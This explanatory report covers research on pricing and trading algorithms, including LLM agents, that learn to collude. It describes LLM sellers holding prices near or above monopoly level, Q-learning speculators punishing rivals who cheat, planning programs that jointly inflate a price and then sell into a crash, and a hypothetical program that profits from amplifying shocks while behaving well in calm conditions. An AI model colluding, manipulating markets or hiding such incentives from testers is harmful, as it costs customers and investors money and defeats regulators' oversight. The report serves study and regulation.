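The use of pricing software is a poor measure of cooperation. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) cite a 2017 European Commission report in which most online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those firms used software to track or set prices. Most such programs follow simple rules, and many may compete hard. Good evidence comes from only a few petrol markets, so nobody can yet say what share of automated markets has cooperative prices.

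### People and programs compared

In laboratory markets, pairs of people often keep prices high, but groups of four seldom do. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reported this from games in which people chose how much to produce instead of what price to charge.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of LLM sellers in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning programs. Every seller used the same version of DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to value future profits highly. They did ten runs for each number of sellers. Each run lasted up to 1,000 periods but ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 periods.

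Keppo and colleagues compare all prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, so the table uses each market's own competitive price, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | LLMs' price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
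| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Three LLMs charged the full monopoly price. Cooperation weakened with four sellers and again with five, but it did not disappear. Keppo and colleagues report that five sellers priced only 3 per cent above the competitive level, mainly because they used the competitive price for two sellers as the benchmark. The five sellers' prices also never met the test for stability. The $1.51 reported for them is the average of the lowest price in the final period of each run, so most of the sellers were charging more.

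Hillenbrand and colleagues provide a direct comparison with people. Their participants designed pricing rules instead of setting prices themselves. Each rule competed with another person's rule for 50 periods, with the cheaper seller making the only sale in each period. A rule could, for example, match the rival's price after losing a sale and otherwise keep the same price. Warnings about price wars led people to design more cooperative rules, and prices were highest when the experimenters offered a ready-made rule that copied the rival's last price.

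The researchers then had LLMs design the rules. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached substantially higher prices than people did. LLMs without this ability reached low prices because they undercut more often. Earlier experiments had found self-taught programs more collusive than people in small markets, but this comparison suggests that whether programs collude more than people depends on the program.

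### Markets of unlike programs

Rivals in a real market may buy different software and give it different goals. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences between two sellers, again with ten runs each.

| Pair of sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | $1.80 |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | $1.78 |
| One patient LLM and one told to value only today's profit | $1.62 |
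| Two patient LLMs, but only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 |
| A patient LLM and a trained Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 |
| A patient LLM and a trained Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 |
| Two LLMs told to value only today's profit | $1.47 |

For the two pairs that include a Q-learning program, the figure is the lower of the two final prices, because their prices never settled. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning program cannot interpret an LLM's attempts to signal cooperation. But having an unfamiliar partner may be enough to explain the result. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs also stopped cooperating when they met new partners of their own kind, and they needed far more than 1,000 periods to recover.

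Pairing LLMs of different sizes barely affected the price, but the pair took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the larger LLM held its price fairly steady and the smaller one learned to follow.

Keppo and colleagues found less reassuring effects when they repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5 mini, using five runs for each pair. Two patient sellers charged $2.31. The price fell to $2.00 when one of them valued only today's profit, and to $2.09 when only one could see the other's prices. All three prices are above the monopoly level of $1.92, so differences between sellers can weaken cooperation and still leave customers with very high prices.

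Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed LLMs from four companies. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. Lee used each company's cheapest type of model and kept reasoning to a minimum. The table uses Calvano and colleagues' profit index, on which 100 per cent is the monopoly level.

| Four sellers | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
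| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned low profits at an average price of $2.62, which was so high that many customers bought nothing. Across all the combinations, mixed markets averaged 31 per cent and uniform markets 40 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

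Opening prices explain much of the variation. Gemini always started at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, and both usually stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a high price. When a market had three sellers, one of each model, they started lower on average and pulled the price down before it could settle. The effects of particular mixtures are uncertain, because none remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The price drop in the fully mixed market is the best supported, since it was almost the same in both halves of the data.

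Four Claude or four Gemini sellers did much better than groups of four people usually do, but they did little to defend their high prices. After period 30, they cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. If one seller drops from the monopoly price to $1.50 while the other three keep their prices unchanged, its profit rises by about 70 per cent. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged six cents less on average than Gemini and earned more. Such high prices may last among passive programs and collapse when an aggressive competitor arrives.

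### Warnings and penalties

Instructing a program not to collude works in some experiments and fails in others. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to avoid collusion, the price in the patient pair fell from $2.31 to $1.04, close to cost. In Garra's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average price only from $1.73 to $1.58, still above the competitive level.

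Garra also tested a penalty that grew with the size and duration of overcharging. The LLMs were given only their reduced profits, not the rule, but the price still fell to $1.51. Adding a third seller that set random prices around $1.47 had the largest effect, lowering the LLMs' price to about $1.33. Each result comes from only seven runs.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with enforcement in markets where pairs of LLMs chose how much to produce. With enforcement, a separate program checked the public results for evidence of coordination and imposed penalties from a published list. Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without any rules and 5.6 per cent of runs with enforcement. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. Pairs of models from different companies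 colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Penalties are therefore a safer basis for regulation than instructions. A shop owner has little reason to add an instruction that reduces profits, and a regulator would struggle to check that it was there.

### One pricing service for many rivals

Prices can also rise because competitors hand their pricing decisions to the same company. If both petrol stations in the earlier example used one service that had their cost and sales data, it could recommend $1.50 to both, and neither station's program would have to learn how the other responds. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the service as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Assad and colleagues could not see whether neighbouring German stations used the same supplier, so they could not separate this explanation from independent learning.

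The best-known case concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and the US Justice Department alleged that landlords used the software and one another's private data to coordinate higher rents. By mid-2023 the company faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to Clark and Ershov. Keppo and colleagues report that the Justice Department's settlement, published as a proposed judgment in 2026, targets the use of competitors' non-public information.

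Competition law generally prohibits agreements between rivals, not high prices in themselves. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that in most countries a firm would not break the law by independently adopting pricing software, even if the programs later learned to keep prices high. Shared pricing services are easier to challenge, because the firms using them have all dealt with the same supplier.

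California amended its antitrust law, effective January 2026, to address shared pricing software. The amendment covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence prices, according to the wording quoted in Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*. Customers rely on that wording in a lawsuit over the petrol-pricing program Kalibrate. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* reports their allegation that stations handed their pricing decisions to a common algorithm and gained access to confidential information through it.

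Independent learning is harder to regulate. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them and flagging any that punish price cuts. Such a test would catch Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, but it could miss Lee's LLMs, which kept prices high but rarely punished price cuts. A regulator would also need to check whether the program sets prices above the competitive level.

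### Visible prices and steady demand

Shared data can support high prices even when people make the decisions. In Melbourne, six large petrol retailers bought access to one another's prices through a private platform, and margins rose by about 30 per cent over seven years, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Byrne's *Negotiating Coordination* (2026) describes three years of failed bargaining and several price wars before the retailers settled on a stable pattern.

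Keppo and colleagues' model shows why visibility matters. Let ρ be the chance that a rival notices a price cut. With the profits from the patience condition, and a rival that competes forever once it notices, high prices can last if

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/[π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N)]

Suppose a seller earns 20 by undercutting, 15 by cooperating and 10 by competing. Cooperation then requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 if rivals notice every price cut, 0.67 if they notice half and 0.91 if they notice one in ten. The LLM experiment fits the prediction that cooperation is harder to sustain when rivals notice fewer cuts. In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, and the rival undercut it at $1.55. Germany's public price records may therefore help stations cooperate as well as help drivers find cheap petrol.

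Changes in demand can weaken cooperation by making undercutting more profitable on some days. Suppose a busy day doubles all three profits, but later days are ordinary. Undercutting now gains 10 instead of 5, while the loss on each later day is still 5, so the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If prices are hidden, a seller may also mistake a quiet day for a rival's price cut and start a price war. However, programs in the original Q-learning and LLM experiments kept prices high when demand varied at random, so steady demand seems helpful but not essential.

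Cooperation is most likely when two or three patient sellers can see one another's prices. It weakens more reliably when a seller values only today's profit, or can cut its price secretly, than when a seller uses a different brand of LLM. More sellers usually make cooperation harder, but four similar programs can sometimes sustain cooperative prices, which four people rarely do.

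## When trading algorithms cooperate with one another

Petrol stations cooperate by keeping prices high. Traders in shares and bonds can cooperate by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, or by limiting how much they trade on what they know. Such cooperation costs other investors money but need not disturb the market. In recent simulations, however, trading programs have also cooperated in ways that produce bubbles and crashes.

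### Nasdaq's missing eighths

Human traders cooperated with one another before algorithms did. In the early 1990s, dealers on the American exchange Nasdaq quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded shares in 1991 and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of them. Similar shares on the New York Stock Exchange traded at the full range of eighths. Dealers who quote only even eighths cannot have a spread below 25 cents, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them immediately lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

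Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, according to a follow-up study by Christie, Harris and Schultz. The dealers' costs cannot have halved overnight, so the wide spreads were probably a convention.

Popular shares often had more than ten dealers, though even four sellers usually find it hard to cooperate. Being able to see one another's quotes helped the dealers do so. Brokers also sent many orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price, so undercutting won little extra business. The US Justice Department, which settled a case against 24 firms in 1996, alleged that traders had also pressured colleagues who broke the convention. The Nasdaq case is therefore a good precedent for lasting cooperation among many rivals, but poor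 evidence that people can manage it without communicating.

### Market makers that learn

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2022) studied market-making programs that used Q-learning to set prices for customers who sometimes had better information about the asset. The programs learned to protect themselves against informed customers and to adjust their prices after each trade, much as theory predicts. But they also charged more than the competitive price, by an amount that shrank as more programs joined.

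Retaliation cannot explain the mark-up, because the programs did not take rivals' earlier quotes into account. The result looks more like the accidental cooperation seen among some pricing programs. The mark-up also tended to be smaller when customers had a bigger information advantage, so investors may pay the most when trading with them is least risky for the programs.

### Informed traders who hold back

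Traders with private information can cooperate by using less of it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators, played by Q-learning programs, learn about changes in an asset's value before anyone else. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who ignore new information, and noise traders, who trade at random. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the game as a generalised version of Kyle's 1985 model, a standard account of how informed trading moves prices.

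Suppose two speculators learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete: 4,000 each | $108.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back: 3,000 each | $106.00 | $18,000 each |
| One cheats: 4,500 against 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The payoffs have the same structure as the petrol stations'. By the patience condition, speculators can keep holding back if the weight δ on the next period's profit is at least (20,250 − 18,000)/(20,250 − 16,000), or about 0.53. But petrol stations can see each other's prices, whereas speculators see only a market price that noise traders also move.

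Goldstein, one of the three researchers, reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that the programs colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. The two kinds of collusion had different causes.

With little noise, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy, in which they held back until the price passed a threshold, then traded aggressively as punishment. In the example, cheating raises the price from $106.00 to $107.50, so a program could set its threshold at $106.75. If noise typically moves the price by 25 cents, this threshold catches almost every cheat and raises a false alarm about once in 740 periods. If noise typically moves the price by $1.50, the program misses 31 per cent of cheats and punishes its partner in 31 per cent of the periods when the partner has not cheated.

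With a lot of noise, the programs traded less aggressively because unlucky losses made them underestimate the profit from large orders. Suppose noise traders raise or lower the price by $6 with equal chance. A speculator who buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000 earns $20,250 on average, but loses $6,750 when noise traders raise the price. After that loss, a Q-learning program with a learning rate of 0.15 that considers only immediate profit lowers its estimate for the large order from $20,250 to $16,200. Its estimate for a small order is $18,000, so it stops placing large ones and rarely gets the results that would correct the mistake. An overestimate does get corrected, because the program keeps placing large orders. Profits vary most for large orders, so the programs abandon them too often. Dou and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity".

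The mistake raises everyone's profits only if the programs make it together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that a market can be efficient even when its traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. Programs that learn in the same way, however, may make the same errors. This sort of collusion should be easier to break, because a rival that buys 4,500 shares against an over-cautious program earns the extra $2,250 and meets no retaliation.

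### What collusion does to prices and liquidity

In the example, competing speculators close $8 of the $12 gap between the price and the share's true value, while colluding ones close only $6. Other investors therefore learn less from the price. Goldstein reports that both kinds of collusion also reduced liquidity.

Kyle's model helps to explain why. The market maker sees only the total of all orders and has to estimate how much of it reflects news. Let *B* be the number of shares the speculators buy for each dollar of good news, σ*v* the typical size of the news and σ*u* the typical size of the noise traders' orders. The market maker's best estimate raises the price per share bought by

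λ = *B*σ*v*²/(*B*²σ*v*² + σ*u*²)

Two competing speculators choose *B* = 2/(3λ), and two colluding ones choose *B* = 1/(2λ). Substituting these into the formula gives λ of about 0.47σ*v*/σ*u* with competition and 0.50σ*v*/σ*u* with collusion. If the news is typically worth $10 and noise traders' orders typically come to 5,000 shares, an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 94 cents in the competitive market and by $1.00 in the collusive one. When speculators buy fewer shares on the same news, each extra share in the total is a sign of bigger news, so every investor's order moves the price further.

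The same model suggests why punishment needs a somewhat inefficient market. Colluding speculators here buy 500 shares per dollar of news, or typically 5,000 shares, as many as the noise traders. When the news is worth $12, cheating adds only 1,500 shares, which is hard to detect against that much noise. Less noise would not make cheating easier to detect, because the market maker would learn more from each order and the speculators would have to trade less. The long-term investors in the simulation can loosen this constraint by keeping prices from fully reflecting the information in orders. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, collusion through punishment arises only when price efficiency and information asymmetry are not too high, while the shared learning bias persists even in efficient markets.

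Goldstein argues that such simulations are more credible than laboratory experiments on people, because a program cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is a fair point about Q-learning programs, but the bigger doubt is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that the market maker in this simulation sets prices by a fixed rule. It also objects that such models generally rely on designated dealers, whereas in modern markets the same firm may both speculate and provide liquidity. In such a market, a speculator that held back would leave room for market makers who were themselves looking for information.

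### Programs that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning programs react to what has worked before. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), the same three researchers give the speculators programs that also predict how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The other important participants are trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but only to a limited extent. In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton introduced the work to a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

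A simple example shows how speculators can profit from trend followers. A share is worth $100 throughout, and each 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by $1. Two speculators can each afford 2,000 shares. Trend followers respond once to each of the speculators' moves, trading 500 shares for every dollar the price has changed.

| Step | Price movement | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 4,000 shares | $100 to $104 | $102 |
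| Trend followers buy 2,000 | $104 to $106 | $105 |
| Speculators sell 4,000 | $106 to $102 | $104 |
| Trend followers sell 2,000 | $102 to $100 | $101 |

The speculators make $4,000 each, and the trend followers lose the combined $8,000. A speculator who tried this alone with 2,000 shares would make only $2,000, because a smaller rise attracts fewer followers, so each gains from the other's participation. But each also has an incentive to sell first. If one sells its 2,000 shares just before the other, it makes $6,000 and leaves its partner with $2,000. If both kept trying to sell earlier, they would end up selling before the trend followers had bought, and the scheme would fail.

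In the simulations, the programs solved this problem without communicating. When the asset's true value rose, they pushed the price well above it, then sold until the price matched the true value again. Goldstein writes that this mechanism somewhat resembles the price-trigger strategies but is more complex. Goldstein's presentation of the results describes a "crash-like reversal" when the speculators sell together. Neither competing speculators nor the simpler learning programs behaved this way. Prices were also more volatile than in a competitive market.

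The same programs can therefore produce both collusion and crashes. In the earlier simulation, cooperating speculators traded too little and prices moved less than the news justified. Here they trade too much and prices overshoot, so their cooperation, though stable among themselves, makes the market less stable for everyone else. Trend followers make the further trades that each one-point price movement sets off, which are *k* in the flash-crash formula. A fund started such a chain by accident on 6 May 2010, but these speculators start one deliberately and time their exit.

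The scheme works only if people or programs keep chasing trends. It would stop being profitable if they learned from their losses or if arbitrageurs had enough money to sell heavily at $106, but neither is guaranteed. In earlier experiments, LLM traders also expected recent price movements to continue, so new technology may add both trend followers and the speculators who exploit them.

### The Bank of England's warnings

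Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had raised a similar possibility before the planning study appeared. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech he gave in May 2024, describes two hypothetical trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. Hall's concern is that investors would move their money to whichever design performed best, leaving a market of similar programs that could all fail when conditions changed. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It might learn to collude. It might also learn that it earns most in unstable markets, which would give it a reason to make any shock worse, though nobody would notice this on an ordinary day.

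Hall called the speech an extended thought experiment and said the risks came from possible future programs, not from anything visible in the market at the time. The evidence for its claims varies widely.

| Claim in the speech | Basis |
|---|---|
| Similar risk limits can cause self-reinforcing selling | Observed in flash crashes |
| Very capable traders using similar methods can fail together | Observed among people in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed |
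| Neural networks can misread a tiny change in their input | Observed in image recognition, not in trading |
| Programs can collude without instructions to do so | Simulated by Dou, Goldstein and Ji |
| A program may learn to amplify shocks for profit | Hall's own reasoning in 2024; the planning study has since simulated a version of it |

Hall cites a Dutch regulator's survey, which found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical forms rather than neural networks. Hall understood that some firms used neural networks to look for trading signals, then put those signals into more predictable programs. Hall's proposed safeguards include loss limits, an off switch, and tests in simulated markets with other learning programs. A firm could also train a program on the regulator's rule book, provided the firm checked that the program followed the rules even when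 violations were unlikely to be caught. Testing for Flo's hidden incentive would require simulated shocks, since the program might behave well in calm conditions.

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). Hall gave a speech on the subject on 11 November 2026, which the Bank of England (2026) published as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall's committee issued a related warning later that month. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the committee had examined what might happen if many agents respond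 to similar information or interact across different firms.

These are warnings about what could happen. When Dou and Goldstein first publicised their results, Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported no evidence of AI collusion in real financial markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers do not have data on which traders use which algorithms. Christie and Schultz could detect the Nasdaq dealers' convention from published quotes alone, since half the possible prices were missing. Speculators who hold back would be much harder to catch, because the price would move less than the news justified, and outsiders would not know the news.

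## Exchange safeguards and what states have in their place

When trading programs drive a price too far, an exchange can stop them all for a few seconds, reject their orders or cancel trades they have already made. States have no such authority above them, so if these safeguards explain why most market crashes end harmlessly, rival states cannot count on the same outcome.

American markets have six main safeguards, and only one of them reverses completed trades.

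| Safeguard | Trigger | Operator | What it undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause in futures | Stop-loss orders about to push the price beyond a set range | The futures exchange | Nothing |
| Price bands | A quote stuck at the band for 15 seconds | All stock exchanges jointly | Nothing |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | All exchanges jointly | Nothing |
| Kill switch | A firm's staff or its automatic limits | The firm or its broker | Orders still waiting |
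| Cancellation | A trade at an absurd price | The exchanges | Completed trades |
| Margin | A change in the value of a position | The clearing house | Nothing, but the loser has to pay |

### The five-second pause in futures

CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini, calls its pause Stop Logic. The pause begins when a trade would set off stop-loss orders that could move the price outside a permitted range, which for the E-mini is six points in either direction. For five seconds traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange fills none of them.

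In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), CME's chief executive told regulators that in the moments before the pause of 6 May 2010, the sale of 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points in about half a second. The last six points took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders for about 400 contracts. The whole fall works out at nearly 12 points per 1,000 contracts, more than a hundred times the effect that Kyle and Obizhaeva's method predicts for the fund's sale. With λ that high, the feedback factor reaches 1 if each one-point fall triggers the sale of 86 more contracts.

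Trading resumed slightly higher, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. Donohue credits the pause, but he ran the exchange, and nobody can observe how the afternoon would have gone without it. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) offers some support for his view, since the same mechanism had paused the E-mini several times in autumn 2008 under similar conditions. FIA reported that spreads recovered quickly after the May 6 pause, but the number of bids and offers in the book stayed much lower than before.

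The pause also covered only futures. Donohue says three shares kept falling after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, because sellers sent their orders to other exchanges. His own timings support this for only two of them. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after its slowdown and Accenture 104 seconds after, but 3M reached its low nearly five minutes before its slowdown.

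Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, also suspect that the crash was worse because safeguards took effect at different times in different markets. In their earlier simulations, changing the rules during trading tended to drain liquidity. However, the CFTC and SEC found that about 83 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so its slowdowns cannot have directly caused most of the absurd prices.

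### Price bands on single shares

In June 2010 the exchanges agreed to pause an S&P 500 share everywhere for five minutes if it moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this rule with price bands, according to NYSE. Each share has a reference price, which is its average trading price over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint rulebook for the bands, sets them at

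price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The price bands are 5% for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most other shares above $3, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $50 at noon, so its bands are $47.50 and $52.50. A big sell order can use up every bid down to $47.50 but cannot trade lower. If the cheapest sell offer drops to $47.50, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues if, before it ends, buyers take the offers at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses on every exchange for five minutes.

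Bands like these would have prevented Accenture's fall from nearly $40 to a cent. With a reference price of $40, no trade could have taken place below $38. They do much less against a steady decline, because the reference price follows the market down. If a share loses 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5 per cent above the current price. The reference price lags a little further behind, because it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. The share would still be trading within the band, and could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.

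Donohue warned in 2010 that pausing single shares might disrupt funds that track an index. Pauses did disrupt such funds on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds.

A market maker values such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares the fund holds, and often sells some of those shares to limit its risk when it buys the fund. If 20 of the fund's 100 holdings have paused or not yet opened, it can't value the fund or limit its risk properly, so it bids much less or withdraws. The fund's price then falls further than the prices of its holdings and hits its own lower band. When buyers return, the price may rise so fast that it hits the upper band and trading pauses again. One fund that held the S&P 500's shares in equal amounts was down by about 40 per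 cent at its lowest point, far more than the shares themselves.

The exchanges changed several rules afterwards. For example, when trading in a share is halted, other exchanges now have to wait until its home exchange has reopened it. Under the 2010 rule, they could resume after ten minutes. The bands had worked as designed for each security, but links between securities, which the designers had not allowed for, caused the harm.

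### Market-wide halts and the rush to sell

All American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. After 3:25 pm only the 20 per cent threshold applies, as CertFuel notes. In 2010 the thresholds were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow. The best-known flash crash, on 6 May that year, did not trigger a market-wide halt because the Dow fell by just under 10 per cent, at an hour when only a 20 per cent fall would have triggered one. Market-wide halts have been rare. The first was in October 1997, and there were four in March 2020.

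An approaching halt can speed up selling, because anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to do it before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the flash-crash formula, it raises *k* just as the price nears the threshold. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. On 7 January the market fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour. Trading resumed, and within about two minutes the fall reached 7 per cent, which closed the market for the day. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

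The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who wanted to sell after the first halt knew they might have only minutes. American thresholds are six and seven points apart. An industry group that reviewed the four halts of March 2020 concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members included the exchanges that operate the system. But when Hautsch and Horvath studied pauses in single shares on Nasdaq, they found that traders changed their behaviour in anticipation of a pause, and that volatility and spreads rose after it. The pauses also interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, so a pause can be useful even if it does not calm the market.

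### Kill switches, cancelled trades and margin

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. European rules require every firm that trades by algorithm to have one, and American brokers must run automatic checks on orders before sending them. A kill switch could have shortened Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading, but Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. A switch can also protect a market maker at other traders' expense, as the automatic stops of 6 May 2010 did.

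The exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades after that crash, including 7,416 at prices below five cents. The CFTC and SEC valued the shares involved at $212.4 million, using prices from 2:40 pm. This was about 0.4 per cent of the $56 billion traded between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, a total reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME cancelled no futures trades.

The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, so many badly priced trades stood. In exchange-traded funds alone, 21,661 trades took place at 10 to 60 per cent below that price. People who sold at nearly the same price could also end up with very different results. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $15.50 got them back, while someone who sold 1,000 at $16.50 lost $23,500.

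Cancelling trades can also hurt traders who help to end a crash. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $15 and resells them at $30. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale. The market maker now owes 1,000 shares, which cost $40 each once the price has recovered, so it loses $10,000 instead of gaining $15,000. Lee and colleagues argue that the cancellations of 2010 gave market makers a reason not to trade in the next crash. Announcing a clear rule in advance reduces this problem, because buyers then know at which prices their trades will stand.

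Margin is money that traders deposit to cover possible losses. In futures markets, a clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade. If the E-mini falls by 60 points, someone who bought ten contracts owes $30,000, which the clearing house collects and passes on to the other side. If the buyer cannot pay, the clearing house closes the position and covers the shortfall from the buyer's deposit, then from a fund that its members pay into. This keeps one firm's failure from bankrupting the firms it traded with, but a demand for more margin can force a trader to sell in a falling market.

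In autumn 2022, a fall in the price of British government bonds led to margin demands on pension funds' investments. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which lowered the price further, until the Bank of England began buying bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) puts the margin demands on interest-rate contracts at about £13 billion in that episode, compared with £0.4 billion in late February and early March 2026.

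The report's comparison of the two episodes also supports slowing sales down. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many bonds as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank stepped in, but the market coped. The hedge funds sold over a month, while the 2022 sales came within a week. Pension funds also had larger cash reserves by 2026, so the slower pace was only one reason for the better outcome.

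### Cryptocurrency without a common halt

Cryptocurrency markets never close, and no rule halts trading on all exchanges at once. On Friday 10 October 2025, after the US stock market had closed, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell to about $105,000, from about $122,000 that morning. Many smaller currencies lost over half their value within minutes. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges forcibly closed positions worth about $19 billion over 24 hours, a record at the time.

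These forced closures, called liquidations, are automatic. A trader might deposit $10,000 and take a $100,000 position in bitcoin. If the price falls by about 9 per cent, the deposit is almost gone, and the exchange's program immediately sells the whole position. The sale lowers the price further, which brings other traders to the point of liquidation. The $19 billion is the total size of the liquidated positions, not the traders' losses. If every position had been ten times its owner's deposit, the owners would have lost about $1.9 billion.

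Two features of the exchanges made matters worse. Some exchanges closed profitable positions on the other side of the market when liquidations left debts that their reserves could not cover. A firm that owned $1 million of a currency and had bet $1 million on its fall could have the bet closed and be left holding the currency, exposed to any further fall in its price. Binance, the largest exchange, valued customers' deposits at prices from its own order book. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, and Binance liquidated customers who would have been solvent at the outside price.

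Binance later paid about $283 million to compensate customers whose deposits had included USDe or two similar tokens. It did not cancel the trades, and most people whose positions were liquidated that day got nothing back. Bitcoin had returned to about $115,000 by Sunday, but the rebound did not restore liquidated positions.

Stock traders had a weekend to consider the same news, in effect an accidental trading halt of two and a half days. By Monday Trump had softened his tone, and the S&P 500 rose by about 1.6 per cent, after losing 2.7 per cent on Friday. But the comparison is not a clean test of halts, because cryptocurrency traders could also borrow far more against their deposits than ordinary American shareholders can, and a five-minute pause would have done little for those who had already lost their deposits.

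### The Bank of England's plans for AI agents

The Bank of England is considering whether AI trading agents, which can pursue a goal with little supervision, need their own safeguards. A parliamentary committee had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. In April 2026 the Bank rejected the charge and said it was running simulations to test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

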